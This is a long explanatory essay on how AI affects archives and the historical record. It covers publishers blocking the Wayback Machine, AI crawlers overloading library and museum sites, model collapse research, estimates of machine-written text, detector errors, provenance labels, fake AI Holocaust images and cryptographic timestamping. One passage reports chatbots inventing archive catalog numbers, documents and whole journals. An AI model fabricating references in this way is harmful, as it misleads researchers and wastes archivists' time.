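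A smaller, widely cited figure is less useful. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) and The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* both cite an analysis in which 23 major news sites blocked a crawler called ia_archiverbot. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine does not use that crawler. The publishers clearly meant to keep the Archive out, but that line in their files would not have blocked it.

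Publishers say they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of licensing, worried most about the Archive's API, which lets programs request material in bulk. In remarks quoted in *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, he said that AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content" and that the API was an obvious place to find one. He thought the ordinary Wayback Machine "less risky". The Times objected that the Wayback Machine gives everyone, including AI companies, "unfettered access" to the paper's work. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the service an amazing resource but said that anything on it would end up with the big AI companies and many smaller ones.

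Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these concerns are "understandable, but unfounded". The Archive limits how fast any visitor can request pages, filters traffic, watches for new scraping patterns and restricts bulk downloads. Its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. The Internet Archive's *FAQ* adds that news organizations themselves depend on the service. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times saying that its staff had found material there that they could not find in their own archives.

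No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles through the Wayback Machine, and the Guardian acknowledged that it was acting as a precaution. Still, calling publishers' concern "unfounded" goes too far. In 2023 the Washington Post analyzed C4, a large collection of web text that Google and others had used to train models, and found that the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th among some 15 million sites. Archived pages have therefore ended up in training data, though the ranking doesn't show whose pages they were or whether anyone copied them to get around a block.

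Blocking the Archive protects a publisher only from AI companies that would take its articles from the Archive but can't or won't take them from the publisher's own site. There may be some such companies, but Techdirt argues that the blocks won't stop AI training. A reader who runs websites commented under the article that AI crawlers had got past every defense by switching to new addresses. The publisher also loses an independent copy of everything it publishes after the block. The Rocky Mountain News closed in 2009 after almost 150 years, so even an old and respected newspaper can't safely be the only keeper of its articles.

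The public can lose more when a publisher blocks collection than when it only restricts access. According to WIRED, the Guardian does not block the crawler, but it excludes its material from the API and filters its articles from the Wayback Machine's public view, leaving only its homepages visible. If the Archive keeps collecting the articles under that arrangement, a later agreement could open them to readers. A page that the Times changes or deletes while it blocks the crawler may have no outside copy.

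Some gaps have causes other than the blocks. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, reported an 87% fall in captures of 100 major news homepages, from 1.2 million between January and mid-May 2025 to 148,628 between mid-May and October. The cause was a "breakdown" in some of the Archive's projects. A country that relies on one charity to archive its news has a single point of failure, even if every publisher cooperates.

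Pressure on the publishers has grown since the spring. More than 200 journalists signed a statement supporting the Internet Archive, and in June the campaign group Fight for the Future started an open letter to news executives. The Archive promotes the letter in *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine*.

### Crawlers that knock collections offline

Libraries and museums have the opposite problem from the Archive's. They want people to visit their online collections, but so many AI crawlers arrive that the sites stop working. In 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school, surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Of the 43 that answered, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic. Twenty-seven of those blamed crawlers gathering AI training data, and another seven thought such crawlers might be contributing. Many noticed the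 increase only when their site slowed down or failed.

Institutions with a problem were more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is across the sector, but it does show how it happens. A crawler ignores robots.txt and requests thousands of pages from many addresses at once, and a server sized for a few hundred readers cannot keep up. Large organizations struggle too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. The foundation keeps popular pages, which people tend to read, on servers near its readers, but bots also request obscure pages that must come from the central data centers each time.

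The whole Internet Archive site also went down for a time in May 2023, when an AI company sent it tens of thousands of requests a second for the text of public domain books.

How institutions respond to an outage can leave gaps in the record, even though the outage itself destroys nothing. A small museum may put its catalog behind a login or block all crawlers, including those of web archives. If the museum later closes, the catalog may be lost. One remedy is to offer the whole collection as a single download, so that a company can take one copy instead of requesting each page. This works only for material the institution is willing to give away, and only when crawler operators look for the download.

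### Books cut up for training

AI companies have also collected text from paper. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and had contractors strip off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scan them and throw the paper away. US federal judge William Alsup described this process in a June 2025 ruling in a copyright case that authors had brought against the company.

Alsup held that both the scanning and the training were fair use, meaning that US copyright law allowed them without permission. Destroying the books helped Anthropic's case, because each scan replaced a copy the company had paid for rather than adding another. Alsup did not extend that ruling to the company's separate library of more than 7 million pirated files, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over it.

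There is no public evidence that Anthropic destroyed the last copy of any book. The company bought in bulk from distributors and retailers, who mostly sell titles that exist in thousands of copies, and pulping one of 5,000 copies barely changes the risk of losing the text. But no public list exists of the books it scanned, so nobody outside the company can rule out such a loss. Second-hand stock can include locally printed histories, short-run technical manuals and books with a former owner's notes in the margins.

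Libraries have made a similar mistake. Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold* (2001) describes how American libraries cut up and discarded bound newspapers after microfilming them, though some of the microfilm turned out to be incomplete or hard to read. A scan can also skip a page, and no one else can use a scan held in a company's private collection. Any firm that discards books after scanning them could first check each title against library catalogs and set aside those with fewer than, say, five recorded copies. The check would cost very little compared with the scanning.

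### Collecting what owners want to protect

The oldest remedy is legal deposit, a law that requires publishers to give copies of their work to designated libraries. The United Kingdom extended it to websites in 2013. Its six deposit libraries can copy UK sites, including pages behind a paywall, without asking each owner, and they aim to visit every site at least once a year. But each library may show the material only on its premises, and the same item to only one reader at a time. A publisher can ask for a delay of up to three years if earlier access would hurt its business.

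This arrangement gives publishers most of what they want from a block while still producing a copy, but it is inconvenient for readers, and a yearly visit misses a great deal. A national archive can also be a single point of failure. After criminals attacked the British Library's computers in October 2023, its web archive was unavailable for more than a year.

The United States has nothing as broad. Its deposit rule generally exempts online-only works unless the Copyright Office demands them. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring Valancourt Books, a small press, to hand over free copies was an unconstitutional taking of property. Most of the newspapers now blocking the Archive are American, so the largest known gap is in the United States, which has the weakest legal means of filling it.

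Publishers there could agree to delayed access voluntarily. Scholarly publishers already do this with CLOCKSS, a dark archive that opens its copy of a journal to everyone if the journal is no longer available elsewhere. The website operator who commented on Techdirt suggested that newspapers likewise give the Internet Archive a private feed, which it would store for future researchers but not display, so AI companies could not scrape it there. The agreement would need to set a fixed opening date and require the copy to open early if the paper shuts down. US census returns, for example, open after 72 years. Without those terms, a later owner could keep the copy closed indefinitely. A second institution should also hold the feed, because few outsiders would notice if a closed collection decayed.

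Rate limits, which cap how many pages one visitor can request in a given time, are easier to introduce because they need no new law or contract. They work well against simple crawlers but poorly against those that spread their requests over thousands of addresses. Limits tight enough to stop these crawlers also block human readers. Another commenter on the same article complained of being locked out of the Archive after reading two pages. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but any researcher who needs to compare hundreds of captures would have the same trouble.

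One compromise would be to license work for preservation but not for training, but those terms are hard to attach to copies. Robots.txt lets a site give instructions to named crawlers but not specify how its pages may be used, and the instructions aren't included when a page is copied. The developer Nick Heer, quoted by Nieman Lab, pointed out that neither AI scrapers nor the Internet Archive applies the original site's rules to the archived copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on signals that could express such preferences. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, argued that some companies are using that process to build their business models into the web's basic rules.

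Even a clear signal needs legal backing. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets publishers opt their work out of commercial data mining and allows libraries to make preservation copies of works already in their permanent collections. Together, these rules come close to "preserve but don't train", though a library must first acquire the page. In the United States, Alsup's ruling suggests that a publisher could not rely on copyright alone to stop a company from training on copies the company had bought. The publisher would need a contract, which binds only those who agree to it.

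Where deposit law is weak, a private feed with delayed access looks like the best of these options for a local newspaper. It addresses the publisher's main worry and ensures that a copy of the articles is kept outside the newspaper. But it doesn't help a reporter who needs to know this week whether a rival has quietly changed a story, so there is still a good case for leaving homepages and older articles open, with rate limits on both.

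## Keeping human-made records apart from machine-made ones

Anyone who copies a newspaper's website today copies everything on it, including any unlabeled articles that a language model wrote. Even if archivists collect the site in time, they still have to work out which parts people made. Most public discussion of this mixing has been about model collapse, in which AI models get worse because they learn from other models' output. Leading AI models now look safer from this than the early reports suggested, but the research is still useful to archivists because it shows what disappears when people copy from copies.

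### How copies of copies lose rare things

A generative model learns how common different patterns are in its training data, then produces new samples in which those patterns are about as common. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces collapse to three kinds of error that build up when the next model learns from those samples.

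When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare words can disappear, mainly because of sampling error. Suppose a surname makes up one in every 10,000 words of the original text, and a model writes 10,000 words. Even if the model has learned that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the surname never appears. If the next model is trained only on this text, it can't learn the name, and neither can any model after it. A word that makes up one in every 100 words is almost certain to appear.

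Sometimes the model is also too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to the heights of a crowd of parents and toddlers will predict many people of a height that almost nobody has. Finally, training is imperfect, so even a model that could represent the data exactly may not learn to do so. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and usually varies far less.

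The simplest case to work through is a list of numbers that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) with variance σ₀², where variance measures how spread out the numbers are. Each generation draws M numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. After n generations, the expected variance is

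E[σₙ²] = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ σ₀².

With M = 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With a million samples, halving takes nearly 700,000 generations.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one even when the estimate is corrected for bias, so that it is right on average. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others. With M = 100, the variance in a typical run still halves in about 68 generations.

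The center of the curve also drifts. In the maximum-likelihood version, the curve narrows to a spike that typically lies about one original standard deviation from the true mean, roughly where a single random draw from the original distribution would fall. The chain therefore ends up with about as much information about the original population as one example would provide.

Text behaves similarly in simple models. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. So rare terms such as place names, dialect words and the names of minor historical figures would disappear long before anyone noticed a problem with ordinary prose.

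### The experiment behind the worry

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. They trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original data set, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled but relevant sentences about churches. By the ninth generation, the same prompt produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

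Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors it would never have produced. They also got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen, but the conditions were harsh. The model was tiny, and in the worst case each generation had none of the original text. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out rare ones. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that over ten generations of the same small model, keeping only the samples that the model rated most likely made the chain collapse, but keeping a random half did not. Much of the damage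 may therefore come from how people choose which output to reuse.

### What keeping the originals changes

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that developers discard earlier training data with each new generation of models. On the web, new machine-made pages instead accumulate alongside the old human-made ones, and developers can train on both.

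They studied linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If every model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error is the first model's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 10, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by 1.55. The reason is that the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

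Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Replacing the data made the models worse with each generation, while accumulating it left them as good as before or slightly better. Larger all-synthetic data sets slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a similar test with medical text and chest X-rays, in which up to five times as much synthetic data gave little protection.

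In the experiment that should worry an archivist most, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces. Even with accumulation, the error slowly rose. The pictures still varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the reassuring result beyond linear regression. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulation can keep a model close to the truth even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, provided the model meets standard smoothness conditions and each generation adds enough samples. They also construct models that break those conditions and collapse quickly even with all the original data still in the training set. In one, the first generation is excellent but the second may already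 be bad. These examples are artificial, but they show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

Accumulation can also fail when someone selects the data before training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied programs that pick out the relevant variables in a large data set, such as the genes that predict a trait. If they rely on machine-made labels, these programs can discard a variable that matters, and later models then cannot use it.

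Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, tested a case in which countermeasures only delayed collapse. At each of six stages, they added new human text but had the latest model rewrite everything from earlier stages, so older human writing survived only in repeatedly rewritten form. Performance declined as the share of real text fell to about 15%. Changing the training method so that the model ignored words it was already confident about let it tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

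No single share of real data is safe in every case. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines diffusion models, the type behind most image generators. If a fraction α of each generation's data is fresh and real, an error made m generations ago has (1 − α)²ᵐ of its original effect. An error from ten generations back therefore has 12% of its effect with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. In a test over 20 generations, the output spread out badly at 10%, degraded moderately at 50% and stayed stable at 90%. The small language model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* leveled off with 30% or 50% fresh data.

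Theoretical guarantees can require far more human data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, found that the necessary ratio of human to synthetic data is higher than earlier work implied. To make the error shrink as the number of possible outputs grows, they suggest a ratio that rises faster than that number to the power 2.5. Ignoring constants, a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need over 30 million human items for every synthetic one. No developer could meet that ratio, which is sufficient in their model but not the minimum that could work.

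Models also learn from one another. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network and find that errors stay under control if every model gets information from a reliable source, directly or through other models. A closed loop of models with no such source collapses and can degrade other models that learn from it. This result is practical for anyone funding archives, because a well-kept human collection can be such a source only if people can still get to it.

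### When researchers mean different things by collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues agreed about the data, but they looked at the same kind of graph and thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing.

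The widely repeated claim that 1% synthetic data is enough for model collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to mean that, past some point, larger training sets stop improving the model. A model could meet that definition and still be very useful.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that leading models will avoid catastrophic or ever-growing error, because developers keep their real data and add to it. In the simplest model of text, total collapse would take so long that people could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. But they expect rare material to disappear, though they don't know how much or how fast. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, agree that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter. However, they found that image models trained only on their own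 output went from making new pictures to copying their training pictures within several generations.

So far, leading models have kept improving while their developers used more synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-4 in 2024 on a mixture that was about 40% synthetic, and phi-4 outscored the larger model that had generated much of that data on some science and mathematics tests. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that training on one round of synthetic data need not hurt a large model, although textbook-style data produced some of the patterns predicted by collapse theory. Developers use models to rephrase human documents, and they discard answers that fail a test, such as computer code that doesn't run, so they rarely train models on raw output.

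The prediction that AI-written web pages would soon make new models useless has therefore failed. But the usual tests cover mathematics, programming and widely known facts, so new models could score higher on all of them every year while getting worse at, for example, the dialect of one Welsh valley.

### Which harm reaches the record

People often treat three different harms as one: AI models could get worse, archives could fill with unlabeled machine-made text, and people could read and think about a narrower range of ideas.

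Model collapse would make models worse, but it would not change the documents in an archive. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, but that applies to a line of models whose makers have not kept the original text. Anyone who still has that text can train a new model on it. Collapse is a reason for AI companies to value archives, and perhaps to pay for them, but archives would be worth keeping even if it never happened.

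Andrew Peterson, a researcher at the University of Poitiers, called the narrowing of ideas "knowledge collapse" in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). He simulated a community in which people can learn from the full range of knowledge or, at a discount, from an AI that offers only the middle of that range. With a 20% discount, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. The figure depends on the simulation's settings, but the mechanism is plausible. It doesn't require AI models to get worse, because an accurate chatbot that always gives the standard answer would be enough.

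An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) provides some direct evidence of narrowing. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better written, but those stories were also more like one another. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that using a variety of models could reduce the effect. Knowledge collapse would leave existing records intact at first and harm them later through neglect. If fewer people ask for unusual books, libraries have less reason to store or recopy them, which is how most of Sophocles' plays were lost.

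Unlabeled machine text damages the record most directly, because it makes the texts around it less reliable as evidence. In 2024 the news site 404 Media found stock chatbot phrases, such as "as of my last knowledge update", in books on Google Books, a collection researchers use to track how English changes. If a few thousand such books enter unmarked, a historian in 2060 who finds a phrase spreading in 2024 won't know whether the change came from people or from a language model.

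This damage may also be permanent. A person and a model can write the same sentence, so the words alone may not be enough to identify who wrote them, however good the detector. Proof has to come from outside the text, in drafts, dates, contracts or the author's own statement, and most of this is easiest to collect when the work is new. A well-labeled collection can be sorted again at any time, so archives should spend money on recording origins before they worry about the quality of future models.

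### How much machine-made text there is

The marketing firm Graphite used Surfer, a commercial AI detector, to classify 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl published between January 2020 and May 2025. From late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be mostly machine-written, and the share then stayed roughly level. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated itself. At those error rates, an observed share of 50% corresponds to a true share of about 48%.

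A bigger problem is that Graphite's sample probably undercounted human work, because many news publishers block Common Crawl. Graphite also counted articles rather than readers, and its companion study found that most articles appearing in Google's search results were human-written. However, the count could also miss machine-written text, since text from newer models, or text that someone has edited, may be harder to detect than Graphite's test articles.

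Wikipedia had much less machine-written text. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, then ran them on new ones. The detectors flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, which suggests that at least 4% contained substantial machine-written text. The shares were lower in German, French and Italian. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to each other from 2013 to 2025. Similarity can rise for other reasons, such as stricter editing, so the share of machine-written text can't be calculated from it.

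The best estimates of language-model use in scientific papers come from analyzing large collections rather than judging individual documents. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for sudden increases in words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves". They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024, and on about 40% in some groups of papers. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated 22% for computer science abstracts by September 2024, using a method that was accurate to within 3.5 percentage points on test mixtures of human and machine text. Neither method distinguishes between using a model to fix an abstract's grammar and using it to write the whole abstract, a difference that matters a great deal for the record.

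### What a filter throws away

A detector accurate enough to estimate the total amount of machine-made work can still do harm if an archive uses it to decide what to delete. Suppose an archive of 10 million documents deletes everything flagged by a filter that catches 90% of machine-made work and wrongly flags 1% of human work.

| Share that is machine-made | Human documents deleted | Machine-made documents kept | Human share of everything deleted |
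|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in a web archive from before ChatGPT | 99,900 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 5%, close to new Wikipedia articles | 95,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| 50%, close to new web articles | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1% |

In the old collection, the filter deletes eleven human-made documents for every machine-made one, so nobody should run it there. In the new web collection, most deletions are correct, but the filter also deletes 50,000 human-made documents and leaves in half a million machine-made ones, which are now implied to be human-made because they passed.

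Detectors also make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-made, because many detectors treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. Detectors have since improved, and the maker of one called Pangram claims about one false alarm in 10,000. Even at that rate, an archive that deleted every flagged document would lose about 1,000 of every 10 million human ones, and an average measured on typical modern prose may not hold for sermons, legal forms or letters by people who learned English late. An archive can avoid these losses by keeping every document and storing the detector's score with it.

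### Snapshots from before late 2022

The simplest way to protect older material is to keep snapshots from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because an archive can then rely mostly on the date instead of judging each page. Common Crawl's collection from September and October 2022, with about 3 billion pages, is the last one it finished before the release. Wikipedia's full downloads from that autumn and Wayback Machine pages captured before the release are other obvious choices. An archive should keep these copies separate from its working collection, with a list of every file and its hash, and should store additions or corrections elsewhere. It also needs a way to prove the snapshots' dates later, which cryptographic methods can provide.

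Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI labs have already collected plenty of human text from these years, so nobody needs to set more aside for training. But these collections don't help the public record, because they are private, their owners may have filtered them heavily, and a company can delete its copy to save money or settle a lawsuit.

Some people compare text from before the AI boom to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear test in 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive dust. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore sought out older steel, some of it from German warships that sank at Scapa Flow in 1919. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website that lists sources of pre-boom text, and named it after the steel. Robyn Speer, who maintained wordfreq, a database of how often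 people use different words, stopped updating it in 2024 because generative AI had polluted the web text it relied on. Its latest data are from 2021.

The comparison explains why a clean old supply is valuable, but text differs from steel in three ways. An instrument can measure the radioactivity of any piece of steel, but none can reliably detect whether a person or a machine wrote a paragraph. Fallout has faded since most countries stopped testing bombs in the open air, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most purposes, whereas machine-made text will not decay. Old steel can also do the job of new steel, but a snapshot of text from 2022 has no record of 2025, including what people wrote themselves that year.

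The web already contained machine-made text before ChatGPT. Spam programs and machine translation had been filling pages for years, and by 2021 companies were selling marketing copy generated by GPT-3. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the millions of articles in the Wikipedia for Cebuano, a Philippine language, largely by filling templates from databases. A researcher who trained a model on a copy of that edition because it predated 2022 would mostly be training it on Lsjbot's output. A date before the cut-off makes human authorship much more likely, and for English text it is strong evidence, but an archive should still note which material came from known bots.

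### Labels for everything since

Newer material needs a label when it arrives, while someone can still ask the person who made it. A label of just "human" or "AI" is too crude to distinguish among the work of a novelist who used a spelling checker, a scientist who had a model translate a paper, and a company that published a thousand generated product reviews that nobody had read. A useful label would record what the machine did (nothing, correction, translation, drafting or the whole work), which model it was, and what evidence the archive has, since an author's signed statement is better evidence than a detector score. The IPTC, the news industry's metadata body, already publishes codes that distinguish camera photographs, images made by a trained model, and composites of the two.

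The right entry for a record's origin will often be "unknown". A cataloger pressed to fill in the field might guess "human", and a later reader would have no way to spot the guess. Depositors may also lie, particularly if human work sells for more. Archives can ask for drafts or notes in important cases, but not for a billion web pages. For those, the most they can record is the site, the capture date and perhaps a detector's score with the detector's version number.

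Machine-made work deserves keeping too, in its own collection. It includes proofs found by AI systems, and it is the main evidence of what hundreds of millions of people were reading and asking for in the 2020s. In 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages that a language model generated and no human reviewed. That is sensible for an encyclopedia, but historians will not be able to study such pages if nobody keeps a sample. Machines can produce more text than an archive can keep, so an archive has to sample, and it should store the model's name, the date and the prompt with each item where available. Works that mix human and machine writing can stay in the main collection with a label and a link. Separate collections would let a linguist exclude the machine-made one from a search, or a historian of chatbots search only that one.

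## Proving that a record is genuine and when it was made

A label such as "human" helps later readers only if they have some reason to believe it. Without one, they can believe a forgery or dismiss a genuine record as fake. AI makes both mistakes more likely, and reducing one can increase the other. People who learn to distrust every old photograph will be fooled less often, but they will also stop believing the real ones.

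### Invented victims and imaginary archives

A Facebook post in 2025 showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and identified her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. According to Malay Mail's *‘Fantasy-land Auschwitz’* (2025), no such victim existed, and an AI image generator produced the picture. The people who make such posts, many of them in South Asia, do it for money.

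Other posts are harder to catch because their text is true. A page called "90's History" copied names, dates and life stories from the Auschwitz Memorial's own posts and added generated pictures. "These are not real photos of the victims," the Memorial objected in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that the page replaced a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman deported in 1942, with a polished portrait. For Léon Gorfinkel, a French child murdered at the camp, it invented a birthday scene with a cake. Both were real people, so looking up their names would not reveal that the pictures are fake.

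The Memorial complained to Meta, Facebook's owner, which replied that the posts broke none of its rules and would stay up. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found that some of these fake photographs had an "AI content" label, but many did not.

In January 2026, some 40 German memorials, archives and museums wrote an open letter to social media platforms, as Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* reported. They warned, in Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*, that users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents", but gave no figures. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments on false denials with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal fake kept more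 support if the evidence was a written report, but not if it was a video. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so falsely denying a video may work better now. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although White House staff had already confirmed that it was real.

Archivists also get requests for records that never existed. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archive is heavily used, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalog numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Staff at the Library of Virginia estimate that ChatGPT writes about 15%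 of the emailed reference questions they receive.

A false reference can also damage trust in the archive. A researcher who can't find the document may suspect a cover-up, and the ICRC had to explain that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding anything. It tells readers to check its online catalog and look into a reference's administrative history. These checks help with one question at a time, but proving that a unique document does not exist is slow.

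### Fixing a date to a file

Cryptography can prove what a file contained on a certain date, so that nobody can later pass off an altered or backdated file as the original, but it can't show whether a picture is misleading. The procedure has four steps, and free software can do all of them.

The archive first computes a hash of every file. With SHA-256, the usual choice, each hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the size of the file.

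It then joins the hashes in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose there are four files, A to D. The software joins the hashes of A and B end to end and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to",

h(AB) = H(h(A) ‖ h(B)), h(CD) = H(h(C) ‖ h(D)), root = H(h(AB) ‖ h(CD)).

A change to any file changes the root. To prove that B was in the collection, the archive provides B and two hashes, h(A) and h(CD). The reader hashes B, combines that hash with h(A), combines the result with h(CD), and checks that this gives the root. The reader does not need to see files A, C or D.

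Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a collection of 1,048,576 files (2²⁰) has 20 levels. The proof for any one file is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, plus a note of which hash goes on the left at each level. Doubling the collection adds 32 bytes to each proof. Before hashing, good software puts one marker byte in front of files and a different one in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a file.

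The archive then publishes the root in several places it does not control, such as a printed newspaper, other libraries and a public blockchain. An intruder who replaces a file and its stored hash can't also replace every published copy of the root. The company Surety has printed hashes in the New York Times since 1995. In 2017 the programmer Peter Todd used a single Bitcoin transaction to timestamp about 750 million files in the Internet Archive.

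Finally, the archive sends the root to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and signs both together. The authority sees only the root, which reveals nothing about the files. In the European Union, courts presume that the date on a timestamp from an approved authority is accurate, so this step is worth taking even if the root has already been printed in a newspaper.

An archive plagued by invented references could do the same with its catalog. If it sorts the catalog numbers before building the tree, it can show that a number is missing by producing the two neighboring entries it would fall between. Someone first has to check that the numbers are sorted, and the proof covers only what the archive has cataloged.

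### What a timestamp shows

The file, its 640-byte proof and the timestamp together show that this exact file existed by the stated date and that nobody has altered it since. They can't show that its content is true or that a person made it. For example, "90's History" could have obtained a valid proof for its portrait of Waterman-de Jong.

A timestamp also gives only the latest date at which someone could have made the file. If an archive first timestamps a hash of its 2022 web snapshot in December 2026, the timestamp shows that the snapshot existed by then. Other evidence, such as matching copies at other institutions or hashes recorded in 2022, has to cover the previous four years. A late timestamp is still useful because it rules out the possibility that someone forged the file later with the better models of 2030.

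A timestamp also can't show what its owner has left out. Before a tournament of 32 football teams, a fraudster could timestamp 32 predictions, each naming a different winner, and later show only the correct one. An archive can avoid that suspicion by timestamping everything it takes in on a regular schedule and publishing the number of files in each tree.

### Signed photographs and watermarks

A timestamp would be more useful if the file came with good evidence of how it was made. The main attempt to provide this is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a "content credential" to each file. The credential records how the file was made (for example, when, and with which camera or AI model), includes a hash of the picture, and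 ends with a digital signature.

The maker creates a signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate, which is a statement signed by an authority, ties the public key to a company's name. If someone crops the photograph, the editing software adds a new credential that refers to the old one, so a reader can follow the changes.

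A valid credential shows that someone with the right key vouched for those statements, but the statements may still be false. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer found that a multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

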